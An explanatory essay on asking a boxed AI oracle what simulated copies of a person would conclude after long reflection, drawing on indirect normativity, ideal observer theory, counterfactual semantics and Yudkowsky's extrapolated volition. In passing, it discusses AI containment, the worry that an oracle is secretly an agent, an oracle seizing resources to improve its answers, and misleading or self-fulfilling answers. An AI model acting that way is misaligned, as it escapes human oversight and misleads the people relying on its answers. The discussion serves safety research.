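# Asking an AI oracle what simulated copies of a person would conclude after long reflection

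## Question-answering machines and questions about idealized reflection

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions. Most of the questions people imagine asking it are about the outside world, such as the price of a share in three months or the design of a drug. A smaller body of work considers asking it what the questioner would value if they could think about it for a very long time, under much better conditions than real life offers. In the most elaborate versions, simulated copies of the person do this thinking. These copies are computer models detailed enough to reason and answer as the person would.

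The idea appeals to people who distrust any list of values they could write down today, because they change their minds about ethics and know that earlier generations were confident and wrong. Asking a machine what they themselves would conclude seems to give them help without letting the machine, or the company behind it, pick the values. Related but milder proposals are already under discussion. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, examines personalized AI advisors against a background of proposals for "artificial ethics assistants", which would coach a person through moral decisions. Such an assistant would take part in the person's thinking, whereas the oracle would report only the conclusions the person would have reached.

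### What an oracle may do

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes restricting a potentially dangerous AI to answering questions as a way to contain it. The designers put the system in a "box" whose only route to the outside is a single output channel. *Thinking inside the box*, a paper on methods of controlling such systems, defines oracles the same way. Oracles are usually contrasted with agents, which take other actions in the world. In the blog post *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, Steve gives sending emails as an example of such an action. When a reader asked him about a phone assistant that reports the weather and will also call the hospital on request, he classed it as an agent. He liked oracles partly because outside auditors might be able to verify a rule as simple as "nothing except pixels on a screen".

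Such a rule limits the kind of action the system can take, but not the effects of that action. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that even a perfectly boxed system affects the world, because people read its answers and act on them. A "reliable" oracle could be honest, accurate or safe, and these are different properties. An honest oracle reports what it believes, meaning the estimate that its own workings support. An accurate oracle gives correct answers, and a safe oracle gives answers that do no harm.

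An honest oracle will give wrong answers if its information is poor, and a dishonest one can be accurate by luck if its estimate favours "no", it reports "yes", and the truth happens to be "yes". Accuracy also doesn't guarantee safety, because a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. Suppose an oracle publishes a forecast that a share price will fall, and the price falls because people sell. Had the oracle forecast a rise, people would have bought, and the price might well have risen. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that several forecasts can be valid at once, so the oracle cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. One could instruct it to choose the forecast that is better for humanity, but then somebody has to specify what that means. Avoiding that job was a large part of the reason for preferring an oracle to an agent.

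People who argue for oracles often assume the oracles will be honest. Steve assumes machines that always give honest and non-manipulative answers, and argues only that such machines would be worth having. One reader objected that nobody knows how to build an oracle that isn't secretly an agent. In 2022 Steve added a note to his post saying that it has some errors and no longer reflects his thinking. It is still useful to assume honesty for the sake of argument, because several of the difficulties with questions about reflection remain even if the oracle is honest.

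### Values defined by a process

Suppose you have a job offer, and you are tired, so you ask a friend who knows you well what you will think of the offer after a night's sleep. The friend says you'll take it. They are predicting what you will decide under slightly better conditions, without saying what they would do in your place or whether the job is a good one. Doctors ask relatives a similar question when a patient can no longer decide about treatment.

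You might treat the friend's prediction of tomorrow's verdict as evidence about which choice is right, since a rested person judges jobs better than a tired one, though the rested verdict could still be mistaken. Or you might hold that a choice is right for you because you would make it after sleeping on it. On that view the verdict cannot be mistaken, provided that you really did sleep and nothing odd happened in the night.

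The second way is to define value indirectly, by naming a process whose output counts as the person's values. The literature commonly calls this "indirect normativity". *Indirect normativity*, a wiki entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as an approach to AI alignment that specifies an AI's values by reference to, for example, what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. A direct specification would instead list the values, such as health, honesty and freedom from pain, and the list would have to be right when it was written. An indirect definition can leave the contents of that list open, as long as the process is right.

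The process could be extended from a night's sleep to a month off work with good books, then to ten years among people who disagree with you and argue well. Eventually a human life is too short, so the proposals replace the person with a simulated copy, which need not age. They use many copies because one might get stuck in one way of thinking. The copies live in a virtual environment with no bills or war, and they think for thousands of subjective years, meaning years as the copies experience them, however long the computer takes.

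Each step removes an obstacle to clear thinking, but also some of the friend's grounds for confidence. The friend has seen you wake up and reconsider things many times, but no one has ever thought for a thousand years, so there is no record of what that does to a person's opinions or sanity.

An idealized-reflection question is about what a person, or copies of that person, would conclude after deliberating under much better conditions than real life offers. The oracle's answer to such a question is a value prediction.

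### Pursuing the definition and asking about it

An AI can be given a goal that defines value indirectly. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the best-known version, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The designer makes a mathematical model of one human brain and specifies an environment in which that brain will spend centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The model brain then produces a utility function, *U*, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The AI's goal is to maximize *U*.

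People can write this goal down without knowing what *U* is. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it with the sentence "let *n* be the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)". That bound has roughly 4 × 10^29 digits, so nobody could count the primes below it one by one, but *n* is still a definite number. The hope is that a sufficiently capable AI could approximate *U* even though people cannot. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) said he thought this was the first precise specification of a goal that does not obviously lead to terrible consequences when a system pursues it without caveats, but he did not think it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

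The same definition can be used to ask an oracle what the person would conclude after reflection. People then read the answer and decide what to do. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) had already suggested that it would be easier to specify the goal of answering questions within limits than that of remaking the world according to "humanity's extrapolated volition".

A flawed definition of *U* is less dangerous as a question for an AI to answer than as a goal for it to pursue. An AI that pursues *U* acts on its best guess, so if the guess is bad or the definition has a loophole, the consequences follow without anyone's consent. A person who asks the AI about *U* can reject the answer, or ask again with a different environment or number of copies to see whether the verdict holds.

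However, asking an oracle also has disadvantages. An AI that pursues *U* never has to explain *U*. It can act on whatever seems good under most of its guesses about *U* and leave the rest unsettled. An oracle has to state a conclusion in words that a present-day person can follow, and a thousand years of thought may be hard to summarize in a paragraph. The person who reads the answer may then misunderstand it or believe it too readily. Leaving the decision to people is also only as safe as their decisions are good. If they resolve in advance to give the oracle's answer to a second machine as its goal, they are again having a machine pursue the definition, only indirectly.

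### Ana's question

One example will serve throughout. Ana has savings to give away. She can't decide between projects that help people now and projects that would help people thousands of years from now, and she suspects that her own intuitions on the matter are confused. So she asks an oracle:

*Would 100 simulated copies of me, after 1,000 subjective years in a quiet virtual town with a library, say that people in the far future count as much as people alive now?*

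The copies would live a combined 100,000 years, or about 1,700 adult lifetimes of 60 years each. The question fits in one sentence because it omits nearly all the details. To answer it, the oracle needs a full description of who deliberates, where, for how long, with what tools, and what counts as their verdict. This description can be called the deliberation set-up.

The oracle needs to know Ana's present opinions, which are the easy part, and how she changes her mind. That includes whether she gives way to good arguments or to persistent people, and what she does when two of her convictions conflict. The date of copying also matters, because only copies made after Ana reads the oracle's answer can react to it. In that case the prediction may help make itself true, as the share price forecast did.

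The copies' conclusions may also depend on the design of the town. A library of moral philosophy might lead them to different views than a library of novels would, and somebody has to choose the books. If the copies know that they are copies, they may come to care a good deal about the standing of simulated people, a topic Ana has never spent much time on. If Ana's children are absent, grief over a thousand years without them could change the copies' views about distant people, which is presumably not what she meant by better conditions. The set-up also has to specify whether the copies forget things, since ordinary human memory gives no guide to what remains of a conversation after 700 years.

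The next choice is when the copies may talk to each other. If they talk from the first day, one eloquent copy may persuade the other 99, and the hundred opinions will amount to one. If each copy studies alone for 500 years before meeting the others, they may have become too different to understand each other. Somebody also has to decide whether a copy may alter its own mind, for instance by removing a fear it finds irrational.

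Finally, the oracle has to combine 100 views into one verdict. Suppose 54 copies say people in the far future count fully, 36 say they count half as much as people alive now, and 10 say they don't count at all. If the rule is a simple majority, the answer to Ana's question is yes. If the rule is a two-thirds majority, there is no verdict. If the rule is to average the weights, people in the far future count 0.72 times as much as people alive now, which none of the copies believes. The copies' views are the same under all three rules, so even an oracle that predicts all 100 perfectly can't answer until someone picks a rule.

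Ana's question may not have a definite answer. Arithmetic determines exactly how many primes lie below any bound, but Ana's sentence leaves much of the simulation unspecified. If one library would lead the copies to "yes" and another to "no", and both fit the words "a quiet virtual town with a library", then the question has no definite answer until Ana says more. She may find no reason to prefer one library to the other. Even if the copies do reach a verdict, Ana is not any of them, and it is a separate question why she should accept their verdict as her own.

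If there is an answer, a machine could look for it by running the copies, but that would require models of Ana detailed enough to think as she does, and all 100 would have to run for a thousand subjective years. An oracle would more likely have to predict the outcome without running the process. This is not absurd, since the friend predicted tomorrow's verdict on the job without simulating anyone's brain. But the friend could draw on past mornings, and the oracle would have no record of anyone reflecting for a thousand years.

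You can check the oracle's answer about the job offer by waiting until morning. For one of their designs, Armstrong and O'Rourke allow only questions that people can specify carefully and fully, so that an automatic system can compare the oracle's answer with what happens and reward the oracle accordingly. In Ana's case, nobody builds the town, so there is no result to compare with the answer, and nobody could tell whether an honest oracle had understood her or misjudged her.

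In the simplest case, a bad answer sends Ana's savings to the wrong place. It can also change Ana herself. A value prediction is presented to her as her own opinion after a thousand years of thought, which gives it an authority that ordinary advice lacks. She can argue with a neighbour who tells her that people in the far future don't matter, but if the oracle tells her that she would come to think so herself, her objections carry less weight, because the copies presumably considered them and still reached that conclusion.

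## Whether there is a fact about what an idealized person would conclude (from 1952)

In asking her question, Ana assumes that there is a fact about what her copies would say. Philosophers faced this assumption long before anyone thought of asking a machine, because several had defined value as whatever a suitably improved judge would approve of. If nothing settles what that judge would approve of, such a definition leaves value unsettled too.

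### From an ideal observer to a better-informed self

In 1952, the American philosopher Roderick Firth published "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) describes it as perhaps the best-known explicit defence of the view that an action is right if and only if an ideal observer would approve of it. On this view, the approval makes the action right.

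An encyclopedia entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, lists the traits that Firth gave his observer. The observer knows every non-moral fact and is "omnipercipient", which roughly means it can vividly imagine what any experience is like. It has no stake in the matter, stays calm and consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth excluded moral facts from its knowledge because it would be circular to define rightness using an observer who already knows what is right.

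Firth's observer is the same for everybody, whereas Ana wants to know what she herself would conclude. Peter Railton's 1986 version is closer to her question. He imagined a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. A Lonnie who knew all about his own body would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, and Railton held that this makes clear fluids good for the actual Lonnie. The informed self acts as an adviser, so its own tastes don't matter directly.

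At a symposium in 1989, David Lewis gave a more general formula, that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions (*Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis 1999). He listed what the formula leaves open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. In Ana's sentence, "we" are her copies and the ideal conditions are those of their town. Lewis conceded that his theory comes uncomfortably close to implying that other things would have been valuable if people had been disposed differently.

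At the same symposium, Smith (1989) defended a version on which the details of the town would matter much less. He proposed that an action is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason, and if all rational creatures who deliberated that way would share the desire. His example of such a principle is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is at least somewhat desirable. If enough principles like this are valid and they bear on how much people in the far future count, Ana's copies would reach the same verdict in any town that let them reason well. But Smith didn't claim to have shown that there are such principles. If there are none, he wrote, then strictly speaking all claims that an action is right are false, though we might respond by revising what we mean by "right".

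David Enoch raised a further difficulty in 2005 for theories in which the judge's reaction creates the value. We check a watch's battery because a weak one could make the watch show the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined the time, a weak battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if there is no independent truth about value for the judge to miss, defenders of these theories can't say the judge should be informed and calm because that helps the judge get it right. They need some other reason for calling one set of conditions better than another.

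### One adviser for many lives

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that the approach is unworkable even if more information is better. An informed Ana would have to know what each of the lives open to her is like in order to rank them, and it is hard to say how one person could learn this.

The blog post *Against utilitarianism*, by Gwern, reconstructs the argument as a set of cases. If the informed Ana only hears reports of a life, she may miss something that only living it would reveal. A "serial" agent lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. But living entirely in one village is different for someone who remembers four cities, so what she learns about village life depends on when she lives it. An "amnesia" agent forgets each life before starting the next, so she comes to each one fresh. But her judgments at different times may conflict, and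 someone then has to supply a rule for combining them.

In 1995, Connie Rosati questioned whether the adviser still speaks for the person. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, gives the example of someone who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to grasp what this is like for the friends. If she has none herself, she may not care what the empathetic adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want her to. Rosati also doubted that a single adviser could compare very different lives. Appreciating a life of close attention to others takes a different sort of person than appreciating a life of cheerful obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both might lack the stable personality needed to prefer either.

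Norlin thought Rosati had shown that the idea was troublesome, but not that it was impossible. He also noticed that her arguments apply to an adviser who knows everything there is to know about the options, but perhaps not to one who knows only what the person is capable of knowing. Gwern similarly objects that Sobel's argument works only if the ideal judge must never err, a demand no ethical theory could meet. Rosati also complained that the theory identifies people with their current motives, which may conflict with their ideals about what kind of person to be. In a 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers this by counting those ideals among the motives.

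These replies help Ana a good deal, because her copies aren't omniscient and have only a library. But the order problem doesn't depend on omniscience. A copy who reads the case for equal concern across time in her first decade may let it shape how she interprets everything she reads afterwards, while another who first reads it in her sixth century may find it unconvincing. Rosati's worry about the adviser's authority also remains, since a woman who has spent a thousand years away from her children may no longer care about what Ana cares about.

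One reader of *Against utilitarianism* suggested instead that if some well-informed versions of you recommend one life and others recommend another, neither life may be better for you, and the two may be incomparable. A good account of well-being needn't rank every pair of lives, just as a good definition of baldness shouldn't sort every head into bald or not bald. On this view, the theory isn't defective for failing to rank the two lives, and anyone who ranked them would be making a mistake.

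### "She would" and "she would not"

Ana's question is counterfactual, meaning it is about what would happen if something false were true. Some counterfactual questions seem to have no definite answer, even when they don't involve ethics. Suppose nobody tosses a coin. If somebody had tossed it, it would have landed heads or tails (ignoring the edge). It is much less clear that it would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails.

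Write A □→ B for "if A were the case, B would be the case". Everyone accepts A □→ (B or not B), because B or not B holds whatever happens. Philosophers disagree about a stronger principle called conditional excluded middle:

(A □→ B) or (A □→ not B)

According to this principle, one of the two definite predictions must be true. Robert Stalnaker accepts the principle and Lewis rejects it. Both explain counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. On Stalnaker's account, A □→ B is true if B holds in the one world most like ours among those where A holds. Lewis saw no reason to expect a single most similar world. On his account (leaving aside an impossible A), A □→ B is true only if some world with both A and B is more like ours than any world with A but not B. If a world where the coin lands heads and a world where it lands tails are tied for most similar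 to ours, "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false.

Stalnaker handles ties by saying that our language leaves open which of the tied worlds we are talking about. A sentence is true if it is true on every choice of world, false if it is false on every choice, and otherwise neither. "It would have landed heads" is true on some choices and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. Conditional excluded middle still holds, because on every choice one of its halves is true, though not always the same half.

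Now let A be "100 copies of Ana spend a thousand years in a quiet town with a library" and let B be "most of them say yes". Suppose the copies say yes if the library is full of moral philosophy and no if it is full of novels, and that neither library makes the world more like ours. On Lewis's account, it is false that the copies would say yes. An oracle using his account could truthfully reply "no, it is not the case that they would say yes", but Ana would almost certainly take this to mean that they would say no, which is also false. On Stalnaker's account, neither the claim that they would say yes nor its denial is true, so on both accounts the oracle can't honestly tell Ana that they would say yes.

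Ana can remove the tie by specifying more. If she lists every book, describes every room and fixes every random number the computer will use, only one course of events fits the description, and the two accounts agree about it, whether or not anybody could work out the result. Christiano's 2012 definition is meant to be this precise. But a different list of books may lead to a different, equally definite verdict, and Ana still has to choose between the lists.

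### Choosing the idealization

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) is about this choice. His best guess had long been that something is valuable relative to you if, and because, an idealized version of you would value it.

He begins with a robot that maximizes paperclips, whose programmers wrote this goal in one identifiable place in its code. You could make the robot smarter and better informed while checking that the goal stayed the same, but you wouldn't need to idealize it this way to learn what it values, since you could just read the goal. People have no such place to read, only a jumble of desires, habits and principles that idealization is supposed to make coherent. Nobody can require idealization to leave a person's values unchanged, because on this view the values are whatever it produces.

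Some processes, such as brainwashing or a blow to the head, are obviously unsuitable, but others are harder to classify. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose you consider yourself an altruist and learn that the novel would convert you too. You would now call that change corruption, though after reading the novel you would call it insight. Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines and can't explain the appeal to anyone with an ordinary brain. The present Carlsmith would be happy with a world of puppies, but the other version tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. It is unclear whether that version understands more or has become a different person.

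So there has to be a way to tell good idealizations from bad ones. A test that doesn't consult the person's attitudes, such as what they would want if they had full information, may not give a single answer, because people can take in the same facts in different orders and end up with different values. Facts also don't settle conflicts between things that people want for their own sake. If Ana knows some of the facts and still can't decide how to weigh loyalty against fairness, knowing the rest may not help. Any further requirement, such as empathy, calm or a taste for simple principles, reflects somebody's values.

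The obvious alternative is to let Ana's present preferences decide how she should be idealized. But she may be undecided about this too, wanting solitude on some days and company on others. This approach would also put her preferences about method beyond criticism, which is odd because people do give up a method of thinking when they see where it leads. If Ana learned that her favourite method would make her stop caring about her children, she might reasonably conclude that the method was flawed.

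Her idealized preferences can't settle which method of idealization to use, because we need a method to find out what those preferences are. We might instead require only that anyone who goes through a method endorses it afterwards. Carlsmith thinks this test is too easy to pass, since someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips might well endorse the brainwashing.

There is also no natural limit on how much reflection to simulate. One of his examples has ten copies thinking for a thousand years, with another ten checking each step for a thousand years more. He asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or more layers of checking. Ana's question has the same problem. She picked 100 copies and 1,000 years because they are round numbers, so if 200 copies would reach a different conclusion, she has no particular reason to prefer the answer from 100.

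Carlsmith thinks some choices can still be mistakes. The different idealizations might converge, and even if they don't, they may agree about a lot. For example, he doubts that many of his possible selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can call it a mistake to spend his resources that way. Where they disagree, he thinks it is up to him which to listen to, and that he partly creates his values by choosing.

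The problem gets worse as the idealized self gets further from the real one. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter written for a 2026 collection, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants. In one story, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like to send a few ants travelling at close to the speed of light, so that those ants could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer isn't sure that the council's question means anything, since ants who could understand the options would have to be different creatures. If the council gave up and maximized the ants' pleasure minus their pain, he argues, it would mostly be acting on its own view of what is good for ants. An oracle that fills the gaps in Ana's question without telling her would likewise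 be relying on its own views. Her copies start out much more like her than humans are like ants, but nobody knows how similar to her they would be after a thousand years.

In a comment replying to Carlsmith, Christiano agreed that "good is what an idealized version of me would judge good" doesn't really work as a definition. But he thought it a useful rule of thumb for people who are too busy fending off disaster, or competing with each other, to work out directly what is good. They can make a small change to their situation that they recognize as an improvement, then let their slightly better-placed selves decide on the next. He expected this to stop helping quite soon. Once people have fixed what is most obviously wrong, they face hard questions about which idealizations are best, and then about what is good. He also warned that even the early steps aren't neutral, because a person has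 conflicting desires and a change of circumstances can strengthen some of them at the expense of others.

Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested using the view as an interim one until people understand what morality is. He compared it with defining mathematical truth as whatever an idealized version of you would believe about mathematics, a definition that nobody finds attractive now that better accounts exist, but that might have served when people were more confused. Carlsmith answered that he used to think you may as well reflect, because reflection is your best shot at finding objective moral truths if there are any, and settles the matter anyway if there are none. But he had come to doubt that "reflect" names one definite thing to do. His doubt is a serious objection to asking for the verdict at the end of a thousand years, but it seems to me too quick as an objection to Christiano's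 version, which needs only a next step that looks better than staying put.

### What happens when people do reflect

How much this matters depends partly on whether Ana's copies would reach different conclusions if they reflected in different ways. If nearly every way of reflecting led them to the same view, she could stop worrying about the library.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested a small part of this in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They gave professional philosophers and a comparison group of other academics versions of the trolley problem, in which you can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing the death of one, either by turning the trolley onto another track or by using a person's body to stop it. They varied the order of the cases. In a separate problem about a disease, they described the same outcomes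 either as lives saved or as deaths.

Order and wording both changed the philosophers' answers substantially, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than the other academics. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but this didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said that they already had a stable opinion, or that they were experts on these issues. A pause during a questionnaire isn't much like centuries of study, so we can't infer much about Ana's copies from the delay. The result for self-described experts is more worrying, because many of them had presumably thought about such cases for years.

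Studies of group discussion suggest that people's conclusions also depend on whom they talk to. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie assembled about sixty people in ten small groups, with liberals in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and participants recorded their opinions privately before and afterwards. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, and opinions within the groups became more alike. The two cities' participants therefore moved further apart after following the same procedure.

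James Fishkin, Alice Siu, Larry Diamond and colleagues found that opinions moved in the other direction in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). They brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the United States for a long weekend to discuss five national issues in politically mixed groups, with moderators and balanced briefing materials. A control group answered the same questions but did not take part in the discussions. The deliberators' policy views moved closer together across party lines, and they felt warmer towards the other party.

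The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to the mix of people alone. Both lasted days at most, and opinions might drift back or converge over a longer time. Still, the results make it hard to assume that there is a single conclusion a person would reach after talking it over. A cleaner test would put the same person through both kinds of discussion from the same starting point, which would be possible with simulated copies but isn't with real people.

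### What an honest oracle could tell Ana

Suppose Ana's question to the oracle didn't say whether her 100 copies would deliberate together or alone. The oracle correctly predicts that, with everything else the same, 70 would say people in the far future count as much as people alive now if they deliberated together, and 30 would if each deliberated alone. These figures are invented.

The oracle could give her a single verdict, but only by deciding how much each version counts. If deliberating together gets weight *w* and deliberating alone gets 1 − *w*, the combined share of copies who say yes, in per cent, is

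70*w* + 30(1 − *w*) = 30 + 40*w*

This is above 50 exactly when *w* is above one half, so the verdict is yes if the oracle gives more weight to company and no if it gives more weight to solitude. The oracle's information about the copies doesn't settle which should get more weight. A stricter voting rule doesn't help, because 70 copies out of 100 is more than a two-thirds majority for yes in one version and for no in the other. An oracle that answered only "yes" would be claiming more than it predicts, which is that the copies would say yes if they met.

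Reporting "50%" as a compromise would also mislead Ana. She would probably read it as a probability and suppose that the oracle was unsure, and that more computing power or more information about her might improve its answer. In this example the oracle has no uncertainty, and the only thing missing is a decision that Ana hasn't made.

A table would be more informative, with one row for each set-up showing the share of copies who say yes. But with ten open choices of two options each, such as the library, the copies' memory and the children, the table has 2^10 = 1,024 rows, and Ana will want a summary. A summary like "yes in 800 of 1,024 rows" depends on how someone divided up the possibilities. If the oracle splits "a library of novels" into French novels and Russian novels, the number of rows with novels doubles and the totals change, though nothing about Ana has changed.

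The oracle could also tell Ana that her question is underspecified, but so is nearly every question about what somebody would do, and an oracle that always gave this reply would be useless. The missing details matter only if they change the answer. If Ana asks whether her copies would want her to burn the money, the answer is presumably no in every row, and the oracle can say so without asking which library she had in mind. This applies Stalnaker's rule for ties, under which a claim is true if it holds however you fill in the details. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* makes a related point about ordinary moral judgments. An ideal observer's view of a white lie could conceivably depend on the weather on a distant planet, but nobody has given a reason to think so, and we can usually predict the observer's reactions without settling such details.

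The most useful honest reply to Ana's question would combine the last two options. The oracle would tell her that the question as she put it has no single answer, because the result depends on whether the copies meet. It would add that 70 copies say yes if they meet and 30 say yes if they don't. It should also name any other details that change the result.

Ana then has to decide which version she cares about. Asking the oracle which arrangement her copies would recommend may not settle this, because those who deliberated together may recommend company and those who deliberated alone may recommend solitude. If she knows that she tends to give in to persistent people, she has a reason to trust the solitary copies more, whereas knowing that she repeats the same arguments when nobody contradicts her is a reason to trust the others. Or she could follow Christiano's advice and ask a smaller question,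 such as what she would think after a month of reading and arguing with two friends who disagree with her, and decide after that month what to ask next.

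## How a definition of human values became a question for an oracle (2004 to 2012)

Firth, Railton and Lewis imagined an improved judge to explain what value is. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted such a judge to set a machine's goal. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small research organization that expected AI to become powerful enough to reshape the world. He didn't trust the programmers of such an AI, himself included, to write a short list of moral principles for it. If they left out liberty, for instance, the AI might protect people from harm by taking their liberty away.

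Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's "volition", because Fred would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want after changes of this kind. Yudkowsky listed four changes: people would know more, think faster, be more like the people they wish they were, and have "grown up farther together".

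The third change matters most. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, but he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the murder isn't part of Fred's volition. The fourth change is included because people normally form their views with others, which a model of each person deciding everything alone would leave out.

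The AI would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive and act where they agree. Yudkowsky wanted it to weigh wishes by strength and clarity as well as by number, so a strong and clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60%. He also wanted it to discount wishes by "distance", or how hard they would be to explain to the person as they are now. For example, if people's unimaginably distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. He soon doubted that rules like these belonged in the starting design, because they might make it too hard for people to replace that design with a better one.

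He meant the scheme only as a starting point. The AI would first work out what humanity would want in its place, which might be a different way of extrapolating, a constitution, or no such AI. The definition therefore already served as a question, but the AI would both answer it and act on the answer.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considered having the programmers appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would inspect the predicted outcome before the AI acted and return a single bit to approve or veto it.

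He was torn about giving a judge a veto. A judge from the America of 1800, shown the America of 2000, might well have vetoed it. He thought even most abolitionists of the time would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today, so a veto might let people in the past control the future. But he also held that you shouldn't trust a system until you have seen it work better than you do, which seemed to require someone to look at the outcome. He left open whether a judge was necessary, and warned that one would be difficult to set up safely.

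One of Yudkowsky's examples shows how hard the judge's job could be. Babies don't yet wish to grow into human adults, so an AI that extrapolated each baby separately might turn them into something else. The judge would see the grieving parents, read wise-sounding philosophical justifications for what had happened to their children, and have to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky didn't expect this outcome, but he admitted that if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't get all ten right.

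The single bit also means that a judge who admires most of the outcome but objects to a detail has to accept or reject all of it. Someone who questions an oracle can ask about the detail.

### Bostrom's alternative

In December 2005, Michael Wilson wrote on the SL4 mailing list that an oracle would be much easier to build than any of Yudkowsky's designs, but still tremendously dangerous, because people would carry out its plans. He thought it would be hopelessly naive to make an oracle generally available, but that cautious researchers who built one in secret might reduce the overall risk.

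Bostrom replied that he had no settled opinion, but he suggested that an oracle's goal might be easier to specify and sketched an example. The machine would find the most accurate answer it could within five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. He added that people would still need safe rules to stop the machine from, for example, turning the universe into computing hardware to improve its answer.

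People could then ask the oracle how best to build more ambitious AI, or ask it for a cancer drug. Bostrom accepted that whoever controlled the questions would be very powerful and that a foolish asker might ask dangerous ones. But he presumed that such a person would otherwise build an unsafe world-changing AI directly, and he thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a friendly AI.

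He also thought an oracle could help with the Last Judge problem. Its users could ask it for advice on the problem, and they could use it for other things without having to approve or veto the whole future. The advice helps only up to a point, because somebody has to judge it.

Yudkowsky had defined values by an imagined process, and Bostrom had described an oracle that answers questions about what would happen if people did various things. Asking the oracle how the process would turn out combines the two ideas, though Bostrom didn't suggest asking it what humanity's extrapolated volition would be.

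### Why a prediction looks easier than an inference

An AI could try to learn Ana's values by watching her. Suppose she gives to a food bank every December and never to projects for the distant future. The AI couldn't tell from these donations whether she cares only about people alive now, or cares about everyone equally and gives to the food bank because its collector stands outside her supermarket.

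Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem remains even if the AI knows exactly what a person does in every situation. They call that complete pattern of behaviour a policy, π. They explain it with two hidden parts. A reward function, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. A planner, *p*, turns what the person wants into what the person does, and contains all their biases and blind spots. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person if

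*p*(*R*) = π

Every *R* has a planner that fits, because a planner can produce π whatever *R* is. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any set of values.

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They then describe three strange explanations that do very well on this measure:

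- Ana wants nothing. Her planner produces π whatever *R* is, and *R* is zero everywhere.
- Ana is perfectly rational. *R* is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for everything else, and her planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account, every mistake she ever made was exactly what she wanted.
- Ana is perfectly irrational. *R* is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest reward.

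If a planner and a reward function fit Ana, applying the planner to the reward function gives π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. Each of the three strange explanations needs only π and a few more lines of code, which puts it close to that minimum. A believable explanation, in which Ana cares about everyone but is easily persuaded by collectors, has to include extra information about which of her actions are mistakes.

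Nor can simplicity tell a believable explanation from its opposite. If −*p* is the planner that does with any reward what *p* would do with its negative, then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

The two minus signs take very little code, so describing Ana as wanting the food bank to flourish is about as simple as describing her as wanting it to close but always acting against her own wishes.

The argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the believable explanation is a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations like flipping a sign are short. They conclude that an AI needs some assumptions, which it can't get from observation, about what counts as a mistake or a value. Those assumptions could come from people's judgments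 about when somebody is being irrational, since people often agree on them.

Asking what Ana's copies would say avoids the problem, because the three strange explanations and the believable one all predict the same behaviour. If π covers what she would do in the virtual town, it also covers what she would say at the end. The oracle then doesn't have to work out which of her donations were mistakes, because the copies can do that themselves.

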